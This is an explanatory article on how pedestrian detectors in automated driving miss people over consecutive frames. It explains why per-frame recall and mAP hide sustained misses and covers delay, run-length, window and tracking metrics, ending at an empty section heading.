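# Missed pedestrians over consecutive frames: false negatives in autonomous driving perception

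## What does a pedestrian detector do, and what counts as a miss?

A pedestrian detector is the part of an automated driving system that finds people in the car's sensor data. It is usually a neural network, a program trained on example images instead of written as rules by hand. For each frame, which is a single camera image or a single sweep of another sensor, the detector produces a new list of the pedestrians in view. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres between frames.

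Every detector misses some pedestrians. A miss, or false negative, is a pedestrian who is present in a frame but whom the detector does not report. An isolated miss lasts one frame, or a tenth of a second. A sustained miss is an unbroken run of frames in which the detector misses the same visible person. If it lasts ten frames, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres before the miss ends.

### From camera image to brakes

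*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a sequence of modules running from the sensors to the steering, throttle and brakes. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data. The detector turns each frame into a set of boxes, one per object, each with a label such as "pedestrian".

The tracker then links these boxes across frames into tracks, each representing one object with its own identity and speed. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's current position and corrects that prediction with the new detection. When no detection arrives, the tracker can maintain the track for a while by prediction alone, which is called coasting. A prediction module extends each track several seconds into the future. The planner computes a path and speed for the car that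 avoid the predicted positions, and the controller converts that plan into commands to the brakes and steering.

In this design, the detector passes only its boxes to the next module, not the image. Stratil, Fent and colleagues (2025), in *To New Beginnings*, point out that detection errors therefore propagate through tracking and prediction, and that useful context is lost at each boundary between modules. If the detector never outputs a box for a pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to track, and unless another sensor supplies the object, the planner computes a path through space that appears empty.

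The industry is moving away from this arrangement. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain with one network that turns camera images into vehicle commands, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe similar programmes at NVIDIA and Rivian. Such end-to-end systems need not produce a list of pedestrians. Stratil and colleagues note that losing explicit perception outputs makes validation harder. Without a list, engineers have nothing to compare with the people who were really there and can only infer a miss from how the car drove. The same survey covers intermediate designs that merge detection, tracking and prediction into one network but keep readable outputs, so misses can still be counted in those designs.

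Commercial systems are rarely open to inspection, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents every stage of SMIRK, a small emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead of the car and calculates the time to collision for each, which is the time until impact if the car and the object both keep their present motion. For an object 60 metres ahead and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, that is three seconds. When the time to collision falls below four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to the detector, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If it detects a pedestrian, another network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if the detection passes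 both checks. A negative result at any stage means no braking on that frame, so a pedestrian can still be missed after the detector has found them.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to drive. SMIRK's is deliberately narrow: a rural single-lane asphalt road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Even for this one component in such a limited setting, the method that Borg and colleagues followed requires 34 separate pieces of evidence. Several of them are counts of missed pedestrians, which depend on the rule used to match detections to pedestrians.

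### Boxes, scores and matching

A detection consists of a class label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a bounding box, which is an upright rectangle that should fit tightly around the person. A network typically outputs many overlapping boxes for the same person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box in each overlapping group and deletes the rest. The system then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold set by the developer. SMIRK's threshold is 0.448, so its final list omits a pedestrian scored at 0.40, just as it omits one the network did not detect at all.

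To count errors, evaluators compare the surviving boxes with the ground truth, the reference boxes that human annotators or a simulator have drawn around the people really present. An exact fit is too much to ask, so the usual test is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

If a labelled pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and a detection of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together, and the IoU is 0.6. If the detection is off by 20 pixels, they share 2,000 of 6,000 and the IoU drops to 0.33, although the detection still covers half of the person. The minimum IoU that counts as a match is a convention. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) cites 0.5 for the Pascal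 VOC benchmark and 0.7 for KITTI, with adjustments by type of object. Work on pedestrians mostly uses 0.5.

When an image holds several people and several boxes, the evaluator also has to decide which box belongs to whom. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of fairness in pedestrian detection, sets out a common procedure. The evaluator sorts the detections by confidence and starts with the highest. Each detection takes the labelled pedestrian with whom it overlaps most, provided that the IoU reaches 0.5. Further boxes on the same pedestrian count as errors. The result is three totals:

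- True positives: detections that match a labelled pedestrian.
- False positives: detections that match nobody, or that duplicate an earlier match.
- False negatives: labelled pedestrians whom no detection matches. These are the misses.

A detected pedestrian can still count as a miss if the box is badly placed. Borg and colleagues show a box around part of a pedestrian that scores an IoU of 0.3 and so counts as a false positive, which led people on the project to ask how a detected pedestrian could be one. Under the usual procedure, the same pedestrian also counts as a false negative. Borg and colleagues define false negatives more narrowly, as images in which the detector returns no box at all. But in their internal test, the 134,948 true positives and 191 false negatives add up to exactly the 135,139 pedestrians, which suggests that they counted badly placed boxes as misses too. A car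 would probably have braked correctly for many of the pedestrians with badly placed boxes, so anyone who reads a miss count needs to know which IoU threshold was used.

Real misses can also go uncounted, because benchmarks often evaluate detectors on only a subset of the labelled people. The most common subset for pedestrians, called "reasonable", includes only those at least 50 pixels high and at least 65% visible according to their boxes. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) shows a street scene in which this filter leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

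A true negative would be a place with no pedestrian where the detector correctly reported none. These can't be usefully counted, because an image contains a practically endless number of empty rectangles. *Dynamic Object Comprehension* (2022), a paper on evaluating machine vision, gives this as the reason detection metrics leave true negatives out. Ordinary accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right) and the false positive rate are therefore meaningless here, since both need true negatives in the denominator. Evaluators report false positives per image instead.

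### Precision, recall and the benchmark scores

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds:

Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The miss rate is one minus recall. Suppose an engineer runs the same detector at two confidence thresholds on a test set of 50 images with 100 labelled pedestrians. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

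| Threshold | Boxes kept | True positives | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 130 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.8 |

At the lower threshold, the detector misses half as many people but produces four times as many false alarms. Each row shows the detector's performance at only one threshold, so researchers prefer scores that combine many thresholds.

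Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. A perfect detector scores 1. For a benchmark with several object classes, the mean of the scores for each class is called the mean average precision, or mAP.

Pedestrian research more often uses the log-average miss rate, which comes from the evaluation protocol of the Caltech pedestrian benchmark. The evaluator plots the miss rate against false positives per image and reads off the miss rate at nine points, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. With m₁ to m₉ for the nine readings, the score is

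LAMR = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) ÷ 9]

which is their geometric mean. Lower is better. Feifel and colleagues list ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022 with scores of 8.7% to 11.0% on the reasonable subset of CityPersons, a benchmark of city street images. On the subset of people less than 65% visible, the nine with a published result score between 32.6% and 53.3%.

Both summaries are good for ranking detectors. They are less informative about a car on the road, which runs at one threshold that its developer has to choose.

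### Misses against phantom braking

Lowering the confidence threshold makes a detector miss fewer pedestrians, but it also produces more false positives. These can cause phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for something that is not there or not in danger. This happens only if the false pedestrian also appears to be on a collision course, but a detector processes so many frames that even small error rates add up. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) refers to 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system, which is one false pedestrian every second at ten frames per second. The log-average miss rate includes readings at up to ten times that rate, so part of the score describes a detector with too many false positives for any car to brake on its raw output.

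Borg and colleagues set their detector's threshold to limit false alarms. They allowed at most 0.1% false positives per image, or one in a thousand images, and chose a threshold of 0.448 to meet this limit on their development data. On the test sets, the detector alone exceeded the limit because it mistook some simple geometric shapes for people. The network that checks for unfamiliar images fixed this but caused more misses. In the independent verification, for objects within 80 metres, it cut false positives from 330 to 23 and raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or from about 0.14% to 2.0% of them. The result still met the project's requirements. But this filter, meant to prevent needless braking, caused more than nine tenths of the remaining misses, and in the running system an object it rejects once stays rejected in all later frames.

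Whether a missed pedestrian is worse than phantom braking depends partly on who can correct the error. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, with a high risk of death, but highly controllable because the driver can still brake. They rated phantom braking, which they call ghost braking, as somewhat less severe but almost uncontrollable because the driver has no chance to counteract it. That reasoning holds for a driver aid, but in a car with nobody at the wheel, no driver can brake after a miss.

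Records from real roads confirm that needless braking can injure people. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated sudden braking by driverless vehicles run by the robotaxi company Zoox. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions in part to these vehicles, in a population of only 258. All four collisions involved vulnerable road users (people without a car body around them), and three caused injury. Zoox recalled the software, which it said "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision". For about 250,000 Daimler trucks with automatic emergency braking, NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports that may relate to false activation, including 24 that involved a crash and 13 that alleged an injury. One report mentions a fatality, although the document's tally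 of deaths is zero.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), by contrast, closes an inquiry into 695,000 Teslas without identifying any collisions, despite reports about some 25,900 of them. The typical complaint was a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The harm therefore seems to depend on how hard the vehicle brakes, how close the traffic behind is, and whether a person can intervene. None of the three files separates false pedestrian detections from other causes of braking, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how many injuries a given reduction in the pedestrian threshold would cause.

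## Why do per-frame accuracy and recall hide a sustained miss?

Recall and average precision treat a video as a pile of separate images. The same frames in shuffled order would score exactly the same.

Suppose two 20-frame sequences each show one pedestrian who is visible throughout. In sequence A, the detector misses the pedestrian in frames 3, 8, 13 and 18. In sequence B, it misses the pedestrian in frames 9 to 12.

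| Sequence | Frames 1 to 20 (● detected, ○ missed) | Recall | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ●●○●●●●○●●●●○●●●●○●● | 80% | 1 frame |
| B | ●●●●●●●●○○○○●●●●●●●● | 80% | 4 frames |

If the 16 detections in A have the same confidence scores as the 16 in B, average precision is the same too. But at ten frames per second, A never goes more than 0.2 seconds between detections, while B has a gap of half a second, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 metres. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, give a more extreme example in which a detector that finds an object only in the second half of its appearance gets the same mAP as one that finds it in every other frame.

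### Independent and persistent misses

A recall of 90% sounds reassuring if misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that the detector misses a pedestrian in all of five given consecutive frames is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000.

The simplest model without that assumption is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the pedestrian in the previous frame. Suppose the detector still misses 10% of frames overall, but a miss follows a miss 90% of the time. For the overall rate to stay at 10%, runs of misses must begin as often as they end. If e is the chance that a miss follows a detection, then

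0.9 × e = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9)

where the left side is the rate at which runs begin and the right side the rate at which they end. This gives e ≈ 0.011, so a miss follows only about one detection in 90.

The chance of missing all five given frames is the chance of missing the first, multiplied by the chance that the miss continues four times:

0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066

That is more than 6,000 times the figure for independent misses. A run of misses has a 0.1 chance of ending at any given frame, so it lasts 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 frames on average. At ten frames per second, the car drives for about a second without detecting the pedestrian.

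| | Independent misses | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a miss after a miss | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a miss after a detection | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Five given frames all missed | 0.00001 | 0.066 |
| Mean length of a run of misses | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |

A pedestrian is usually in view for more than five frames, which gives a run of five misses more chances to occur. If the person is visible for five seconds, or 50 frames, the chance of at least one such run is about 1 in 2,500 if misses are independent and about 1 in 3 in the chain.

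Assuming that misses are independent becomes more misleading as the run gets longer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more, 14 in all, lead to a crash. If each frame independently has a 0.1 chance of a miss, the probability of missing 14 given frames in a row is 10⁻¹⁴, which a developer could safely ignore. In the chain, where each miss has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, it is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about one in 40.

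The 90% persistence figure is invented, but real misses do cluster, because their causes last longer than a frame. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Someone who is wearing dark clothing on an unlit road, lying down, or half hidden behind a parked van looks much the same in the next frame. The network's weights do not normally change during a drive, so nearly identical images tend to produce similar outputs. Scattered misses like those in A can occur when the detector's confidence score for a pedestrian hovers around the threshold.

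*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) offers some indirect evidence of this persistence. The researchers trained a small network to monitor a lidar detector's internal activations and flag frames in which the detector had missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. About 15% of the test frames contained such a miss. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one, was 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for a frame 1.5 seconds later, where 0.5 is chance. *TRIM* suggests that persistent errors may partly explain why the two scores are so close. However, the monitor was weak at both tasks, and its labels do not show whether the detector missed the same object at both times.

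Persistent misses also complicate the safety case. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier safety case template whose two sample claims are that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template does not address how the detection rate affects the crash rate. In the paper's own method, the hazard is a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in a particular driving situation. The method bounds the rate of such sequences separately for each condition that affects perception, then derives limits on errors in single frames. The same per-frame error rate can therefore be acceptable in one condition and too high in another.

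### Averaging over pedestrians

Recall also averages over people. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, each visible for 100 frames, and the detector finds 9,900 of the 10,000 labelled boxes, for a recall of 99%. It may have missed each pedestrian in just one frame, which would hardly matter, or it may have found 99 pedestrians in every frame and missed the other one in all 100.

The Markov chain above does not cover the second case, because its runs of misses eventually end. For the person the detector never detects, the chance of five misses in a row is 1, and so is the chance of 50. Better recall on the other 99 people does not change either probability.

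Per-frame recall also gives more weight to people who stay in view longer. Someone who waits at a crossing for 200 frames counts 25 times as much as someone who steps out from behind a van and is visible for eight. If the detector finds the first person in every frame and never finds the second, recall is 200 out of 208, or 96%, even though the car is more likely to hit the second person.

Mao and colleagues counted how many frames each object was present before a detector first found it, and these delays show that detectors have particular difficulty with some objects. If a detector had the same chance of finding every object in every frame, the delays would follow a geometric distribution, in which very long delays are rare. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, a geometric distribution with the same mean would put 0.4% of objects beyond 100 frames, but the actual share was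 3.6%. For R-FCN, another detector of that period, the expected share was 5.3% and the actual share was 10.2%. The objects with the longest delays were typically very small in the image, cut off by its edge or largely hidden.

Scoring groups separately removes part of this averaging. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, recommend reporting performance by level of occlusion, since a pooled figure can be biased. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* calculates miss rates by pose and occlusion, and Feifel and colleagues propose a version of the log-average miss rate that can be restricted to one category of pedestrian. These scores can show that a detector often misses half-hidden people. But they still count each box separately, so they cannot distinguish A from B, or show whether the detector missed many half-hidden people briefly or a few for their whole time in view.

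### Delay at equal precision

*CaTDet* (Mao, Kong and Dally, 2018) measures time directly by defining delay as the number of frames from an object's first appearance to its first detection. The paper argues that the first detection matters most in driving because it determines the response time.

Developers can shorten a detector's delay just by lowering its confidence threshold, and a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere has a delay of zero. A fair comparison therefore has to hold false alarms constant. For each detector, the 2018 paper chooses the threshold at which precision, averaged over the object classes, is 0.8, and compares the delays at those thresholds.

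CaTDet is a video detector built to save computation. A small network scans the whole frame for candidate regions, a tracker adds regions where it predicts previously detected objects will be, and a large network examines only those regions. The tracker can help with objects already detected, but the large network can't detect a new pedestrian unless the small network proposes a region containing them.

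The CaTDet paper reports tests on cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a set of driving videos recorded at ten frames per second. On the hard setting, a standard Faster R-CNN had a mAP of 0.740 and a mean delay of 3.3 frames. Of the main CaTDet configurations, the one that needed the least computation used about a ninth as much as Faster R-CNN and had a mAP of 0.741, but its mean delay was 4.1 frames. The difference of 0.8 frames is 80 milliseconds, or 1.1 metres at 50 km/h. That is a modest increase, but a developer who looked only at mAP would miss it. Delay did not increase with every detector. With RetinaNet as the large network, CaTDet slightly improved both mAP and delay.

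A year later, Mao, Yang and Dally found a flaw in comparing detectors at equal precision. Suppose a detector becomes more confident about an object in the fourth frame after it appears. That detection now counts at a higher threshold and raises precision, so the evaluator can lower the threshold and still meet the precision target. At the lower threshold, a low-confidence detection in the first frame also counts. In their example, the measured delay falls from two frames to zero although the early detections have not changed. They therefore match detectors by the false positive ratio, the number of false positives divided by the number of labelled objects, because extra true positives do not affect it.

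### Average delay and average precision

The resulting measure is called average delay. For a given false positive ratio r, the evaluator takes the delay Dᵢ of each object, caps it at 30 frames, and calculates the mean delay D̄ᵣ. The evaluator then converts this mean into pᵣ, the per-frame chance of detection that would produce it if every frame were an independent try:

pᵣ = 1 ÷ (D̄ᵣ + 1)

This is repeated for six ratios (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2). With p̄ as the mean of the six values,

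average delay = (1 ÷ p̄) − 1

Averaging the chances instead of the delays gives more weight to short delays. Increasing the delay from zero frames to one lowers p from 1 to 0.5, while increasing it from 14 to 15 lowers p only from 0.067 to 0.063. The paper justifies this weighting on the grounds that the first change makes a substantial difference in practice and the second does not.

VIDT consists of 120 clips from the validation set of ImageNet VID, a general collection of labelled videos. Every frame is labelled, and in each clip at least one object enters after the first frame. The clips contain about 53,000 frames, 666 objects and 102,000 labelled boxes. An object that disappears for more than ten frames counts as a new one when it returns. Cars are the largest class, and dogs, birds and bicycles are also common, so the results concern video detection in general, not pedestrians in particular.

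The first test of the measure suppressed the first five detections of every object in the output of one detector, R-FCN. This delayed detection without changing much else. Average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames, while mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. A second test raised the confidence scores of detections made at least 20 frames after an object had appeared. mAP rose to 0.70, but average delay was 8.9 frames, almost the same as for the original output. Early detections are a small share of all detections, so they have little influence on mAP.

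The comparison of real detectors included several designed for video. Deep feature flow (DFF) runs its full network only on occasional key frames and carries the results forward by estimating motion. Flow-guided feature aggregation (FGFA) combines information from several frames.

| Detector | Use of video | mAP | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-FCN | None | 0.642 | 9.0 |
| R-FCN, half the training | None | 0.567 | 11.2 |
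| FGFA | Combines several frames | 0.675 | 10.2 |
| DFF | Full network on one frame in ten | 0.613 | 11.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 0.561 | 8.2 |
| CaTDet | Small network and tracker propose regions | 0.555 | 9.2 |

FGFA is built on R-FCN and has a higher mAP, but it detects objects more than a frame later on average. In one plotted example, R-FCN's confidence score fluctuates from frame to frame, while FGFA's climbs steadily and so crosses the threshold later. DFF has a much better mAP than the half-trained R-FCN but a slightly longer delay. CaTDet has almost the same mAP as Faster R-CNN but takes a frame longer to detect objects. With only 666 objects, chance could explain small differences, so the authors split the data into three parts and also tested a second set of videos. FGFA detected objects later than R-FCN in all four tests.

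Average delay has limits as a measure for road safety. VIDT has about 1.9 labelled boxes per frame, so even the strictest ratio allows roughly 0.2 false positives per frame and the loosest about six, far too many for a car to brake for. Because delay is capped at 30 frames, an object the detector never finds counts the same as one it finds after 30 frames. Average delay also ignores everything after the first detection. The detector finds the pedestrian in frame 1 of both A and B, so both have a delay of zero, and telling them apart also requires measuring later gaps.

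All the detectors in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the average delay comparison with detectors from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown. The nearest recent result, in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), concerns computing latency, the time a detector needs to process a frame. As latency increased, a simulated car's driving score fell while mAP stayed at 100.0. This confirms that mAP can fail to reflect delays, but latency is only one source of delay, since a detector can process every frame quickly and still need many frames to find a pedestrian.

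### Long gaps in simulated driving

Whether one long gap is worse than several short ones also depends on how the rest of the car responds. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* using a perception error model, which replaces the sensors and detector in a simulator. The model takes the list of objects in the simulated scene, removes or distorts some of them, and passes the result to the driving software, in this case the open-source system Apollo.

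In one set of tests, Apollo approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The researchers used a two-state Markov chain to hide the vehicle intermittently, varying the share of time it was visible and the average length of each interval, up to ten seconds. More frequent detection prevented more collisions only until the vehicle was visible about 75% of the time. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect. Apollo could avoid a collision even when it detected the vehicle in a small share of frames, as long as the gaps were short enough. The researchers concluded that the longest gap may matter more than the average error, and recall does not measure gap length.

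*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) also simulated gaps about as long as the one in B. The vehicle ahead disappeared from perception on a highway for more than 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The delay outlasted the gap because the controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared. However, both simulations used a vehicle ahead, which is a different problem from a pedestrian crossing the road.

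In Piazzoni and colleagues' test with a jaywalker, frequent short interruptions were dangerous, although they had been easier to handle than rare long ones when following a vehicle. The error model reported the pedestrian in every frame, so recall was 100%, but it randomly broke the link to earlier detections. Apollo then treated the person as a new object and had no earlier positions from which to calculate a speed. As the chance of a broken link approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer predict that the pedestrian would enter its path, and it did not brake. If a missed frame also breaks the track, even the pattern in A could cause trouble.

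The same group's 2023 study used more realistic errors, estimated by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. It fitted a separate Markov chain for each combination of position around the car and level of occlusion. In 500 simulated encounters with a jaywalker, the camera-only version came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, and the lidar version in none. The two versions detected the pedestrian at similar rates, but the camera version placed the person too inaccurately for Apollo to recognise the coming collision. The study is more cautious than the earlier one about long gaps in detection, saying only that they may raise "slightly higher safety concerns" than sporadic misses.

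The planner also caused some of the failures in these tests. In the 2020 study, Apollo failed to safely handle a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road even when perception was perfect. So although the results show that the pattern of errors can determine the outcome, they do not establish a safe gap length for other cars.

### How far per-frame scores hold

Per-frame scores remain standard partly because a common score makes it possible to rank detectors across many models and years. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls mAP and IoU the standard metrics and advises developers to focus more on recall for pedestrians. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares detectors by average precision and latency, and *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) uses average precision to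 rank twenty detectors on drone footage.

Per-frame labelling also takes much less work. The pedestrian benchmark CityPersons is based on 5,000 street sequences of 30 frames, but annotators labelled only the twentieth frame of each. Labelling every frame would have meant 150,000 images, and annotators would also have had to record which box belongs to which person over time. For the same effort, labelling single frames covers far more streets and people. Per-frame scores also draw on more data. In VIDT, recall is calculated from 102,000 boxes, while delay is calculated from only 666 objects. But with one labelled frame per sequence, nobody can measure delay on CityPersons, as Mao, Kong and Dally noted when they tested CaTDet on it.

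Per-frame scores are fairly reliable for choosing between similar models. In the CaTDet experiments, recall and delay were closely related as the threshold changed. The fully trained R-FCN beat the half-trained one on both mAP and delay. But Faster R-CNN had a shorter delay than R-FCN despite a much lower mAP, so the two metrics can rank detectors differently even when each frame is processed separately. Per-frame scores are least reliable for systems that combine frames or skip computation, since these can take longer to find new objects even when their mAP stays the same or improves.

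A good score is also weak evidence that a particular car will drive safely. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for sequences of errors that would make a planner break a driving rule while perception still scored well. It found that sequences with similar perception scores could lead to very different driving. Because the search deliberately targeted bad cases, it does not show how often they occur on the road.

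Recall sets an upper limit on the chance of a sustained miss. A detector can miss a pedestrian in all of five given frames only if it misses the first, so the chance of missing all five can't exceed the chance of missing one. If recall is 99% on frames representative of the road, the chance of missing all five is at most 1%. It reaches 1% if the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame and always detects the others. If misses were independent, it would be one in ten billion. Without knowing how misses cluster, a developer would need recall above 99.9999% to guarantee a chance below one in a million.

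## How is a sustained miss measured?

Measures of sustained misses all start from the same record. For one labelled pedestrian who is visible for T frames, the evaluator writes 1 for each frame in which the detector finds the person and 0 for each frame in which it misses them. The two 20-frame sequences above become:

A: 11011110111101111011

B: 11111111000011111111

This requires labels that follow each person through the video.

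### Runs, windows and people never detected

The longest run of misses is the longest unbroken string of zeros, which is one frame in A and four in B. A frame count means little without the frame rate, because r missed frames at f frames per second last r ÷ f seconds. Four missed frames last 0.13 seconds at 30 frames per second, 0.4 seconds at ten and 2 seconds at two. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.9, 5.6 and 28 metres in those times. At ten frames per second, B's gap between detections is half a second, one frame longer than the miss itself.

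For a whole test, the evaluator can count the runs of at least k missed frames and divide by the hours driven or by the number of encounters, where an encounter is one pedestrian's time in view. Suppose a 100-hour test at ten frames per second includes 5,000 encounters and 40 runs of at least ten missed frames. The detector then has 0.4 misses of a second or longer per hour, or one per 125 encounters. On quieter roads with 500 encounters in 100 hours, the same detector would produce about four such runs, so the hourly rate would fall to about 0.04 even though each pedestrian would be just as likely to be missed for that long.

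A single detection ends a run of misses, so the longest run can understate how persistently a detector misses someone. If the detector misses a person for four frames, finds them in one and misses them for four more, the longest run is four frames, as in B, even though the detector has reported the person only once in 0.9 seconds. Small changes in confidence can break up detections in this way, as Rosasco, Volta and colleagues (2026) note for video detection in general.

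The window rule covers this case. It allows at most m misses in any N consecutive frames, so for every window of N frames, starting at any frame s,

N − (xₛ + xₛ₊₁ + … + xₛ₊ₙ₋₁) ≤ m

where x is the 1 or 0 recorded for each frame. With m = 1 and N = 5, the rule is "one in five". A 20-frame sequence contains 16 such windows. In A, every window contains exactly one miss, so A passes. In B, six of the 16 windows contain two or more misses. These six violations all come from one event, because the windows overlap, so the share of bad windows is not a count of separate failures.

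As long as m is smaller than N, the window rule also limits the longest run of misses to m frames. Limiting runs alone does not enforce the window rule. For example, a detector that finds a person in every other frame never misses two frames in a row, but it breaks the one-in-five rule in every five-frame window.

Neither measure works well for people who are in view only briefly. Someone who steps out from behind a van and is missed in all four frames where they are visible has the same longest run as the pedestrian in B. The one-in-five rule does not apply to them because their record is too short to contain a complete window. Evaluators therefore also need the share of pedestrians who are never detected, whose records are all zeros.

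| Measure, at ten frames per second | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of misses | 1 frame (0.1 s) | 4 frames (0.4 s) |
| Runs of at least 3 frames (0.3 s) | 0 | 1 |
| Five-frame (0.5 s) windows with two or more misses | 0 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Pedestrians never detected | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Track interruptions | 4 | 1 |

The last row ranks the safer sequence as worse, because it counts gaps without regard to their length.

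### What tracking scores say about long gaps

Tracking benchmarks call these interruptions fragmentation. A pedestrian whom the system never finds has a fragmentation of zero, the best possible value.

The most common summary score for trackers has long been multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) ÷ labelled boxes

An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives a new identity to a person it was already following. Apart from the identity-switch term, MOTA counts misses exactly as recall does, so 50 consecutive misses lower the score as much as 50 isolated ones.

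Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) is the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy, averaged over a range of matching thresholds. Detection accuracy is the number of true positives divided by the total number of true positives, false positives and misses. Association accuracy measures how well the tracks fit the people. For each correct detection, the evaluator divides the number of boxes that the track and the person share by the number that belong to either, then averages the results.

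How these scores rank A and B depends on what the tracker does after a gap. The table below assumes well-placed boxes, no false positives and no output during gaps.

| Tracker's behaviour | MOTA, A | MOTA, B | HOTA, A | HOTA, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the identity through every gap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Starts a new identity after every gap | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Keeps the identity through one-frame gaps only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

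A scores better than B only with the third tracker, because that tracker loses the pedestrian's identity during B's gap. A tracker that fills gaps with predicted boxes can remove the misses from both scores. Tracking scores measure the tracker's output, so evaluating the detector requires a separate record of its misses.

The rules for counting identity switches have also changed. cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation 2012*, the original page for KITTI's tracking benchmark, used the CLEAR MOT scores, including MOTA. In February 2021, cvlibs made HOTA the main score and began counting an identity switch when the identity changes after a gap. MOTA values from before and after that date may therefore treat the same gap differently. Volk and colleagues value the CLEAR scores for giving more detail than precision, but the extra detail concerns how accurately the system places objects, not how long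 a gap lasts.

KITTI's 2012 rules also sorted people into mostly tracked, partly tracked and mostly lost. Under the usual definitions, the tracker follows a mostly tracked person for at least 80% of their time in view and a mostly lost person for less than 20%. The share of people mostly lost is the standard score closest to the share never detected, and it includes people the system barely finds. But someone in view for 300 frames and missed only for 50 consecutive frames still counts as mostly tracked. At ten frames per second, that gap lasts five seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres.

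One major benchmark, the nuScenes tracking challenge, does report gaps in seconds. According to Hoss (2023), *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, its scores include the average time a tracker takes to start a track, which resembles detection delay, and the average longest gap, which is a longest-run measure. Both are averages over objects, so they can hide a long gap. If 99 pedestrians have no gap and one has a gap of five seconds, the average longest gap is 0.05 seconds. The number of pedestrians with a gap above some limit would show the problem more clearly.

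### Stating the rule in temporal logic

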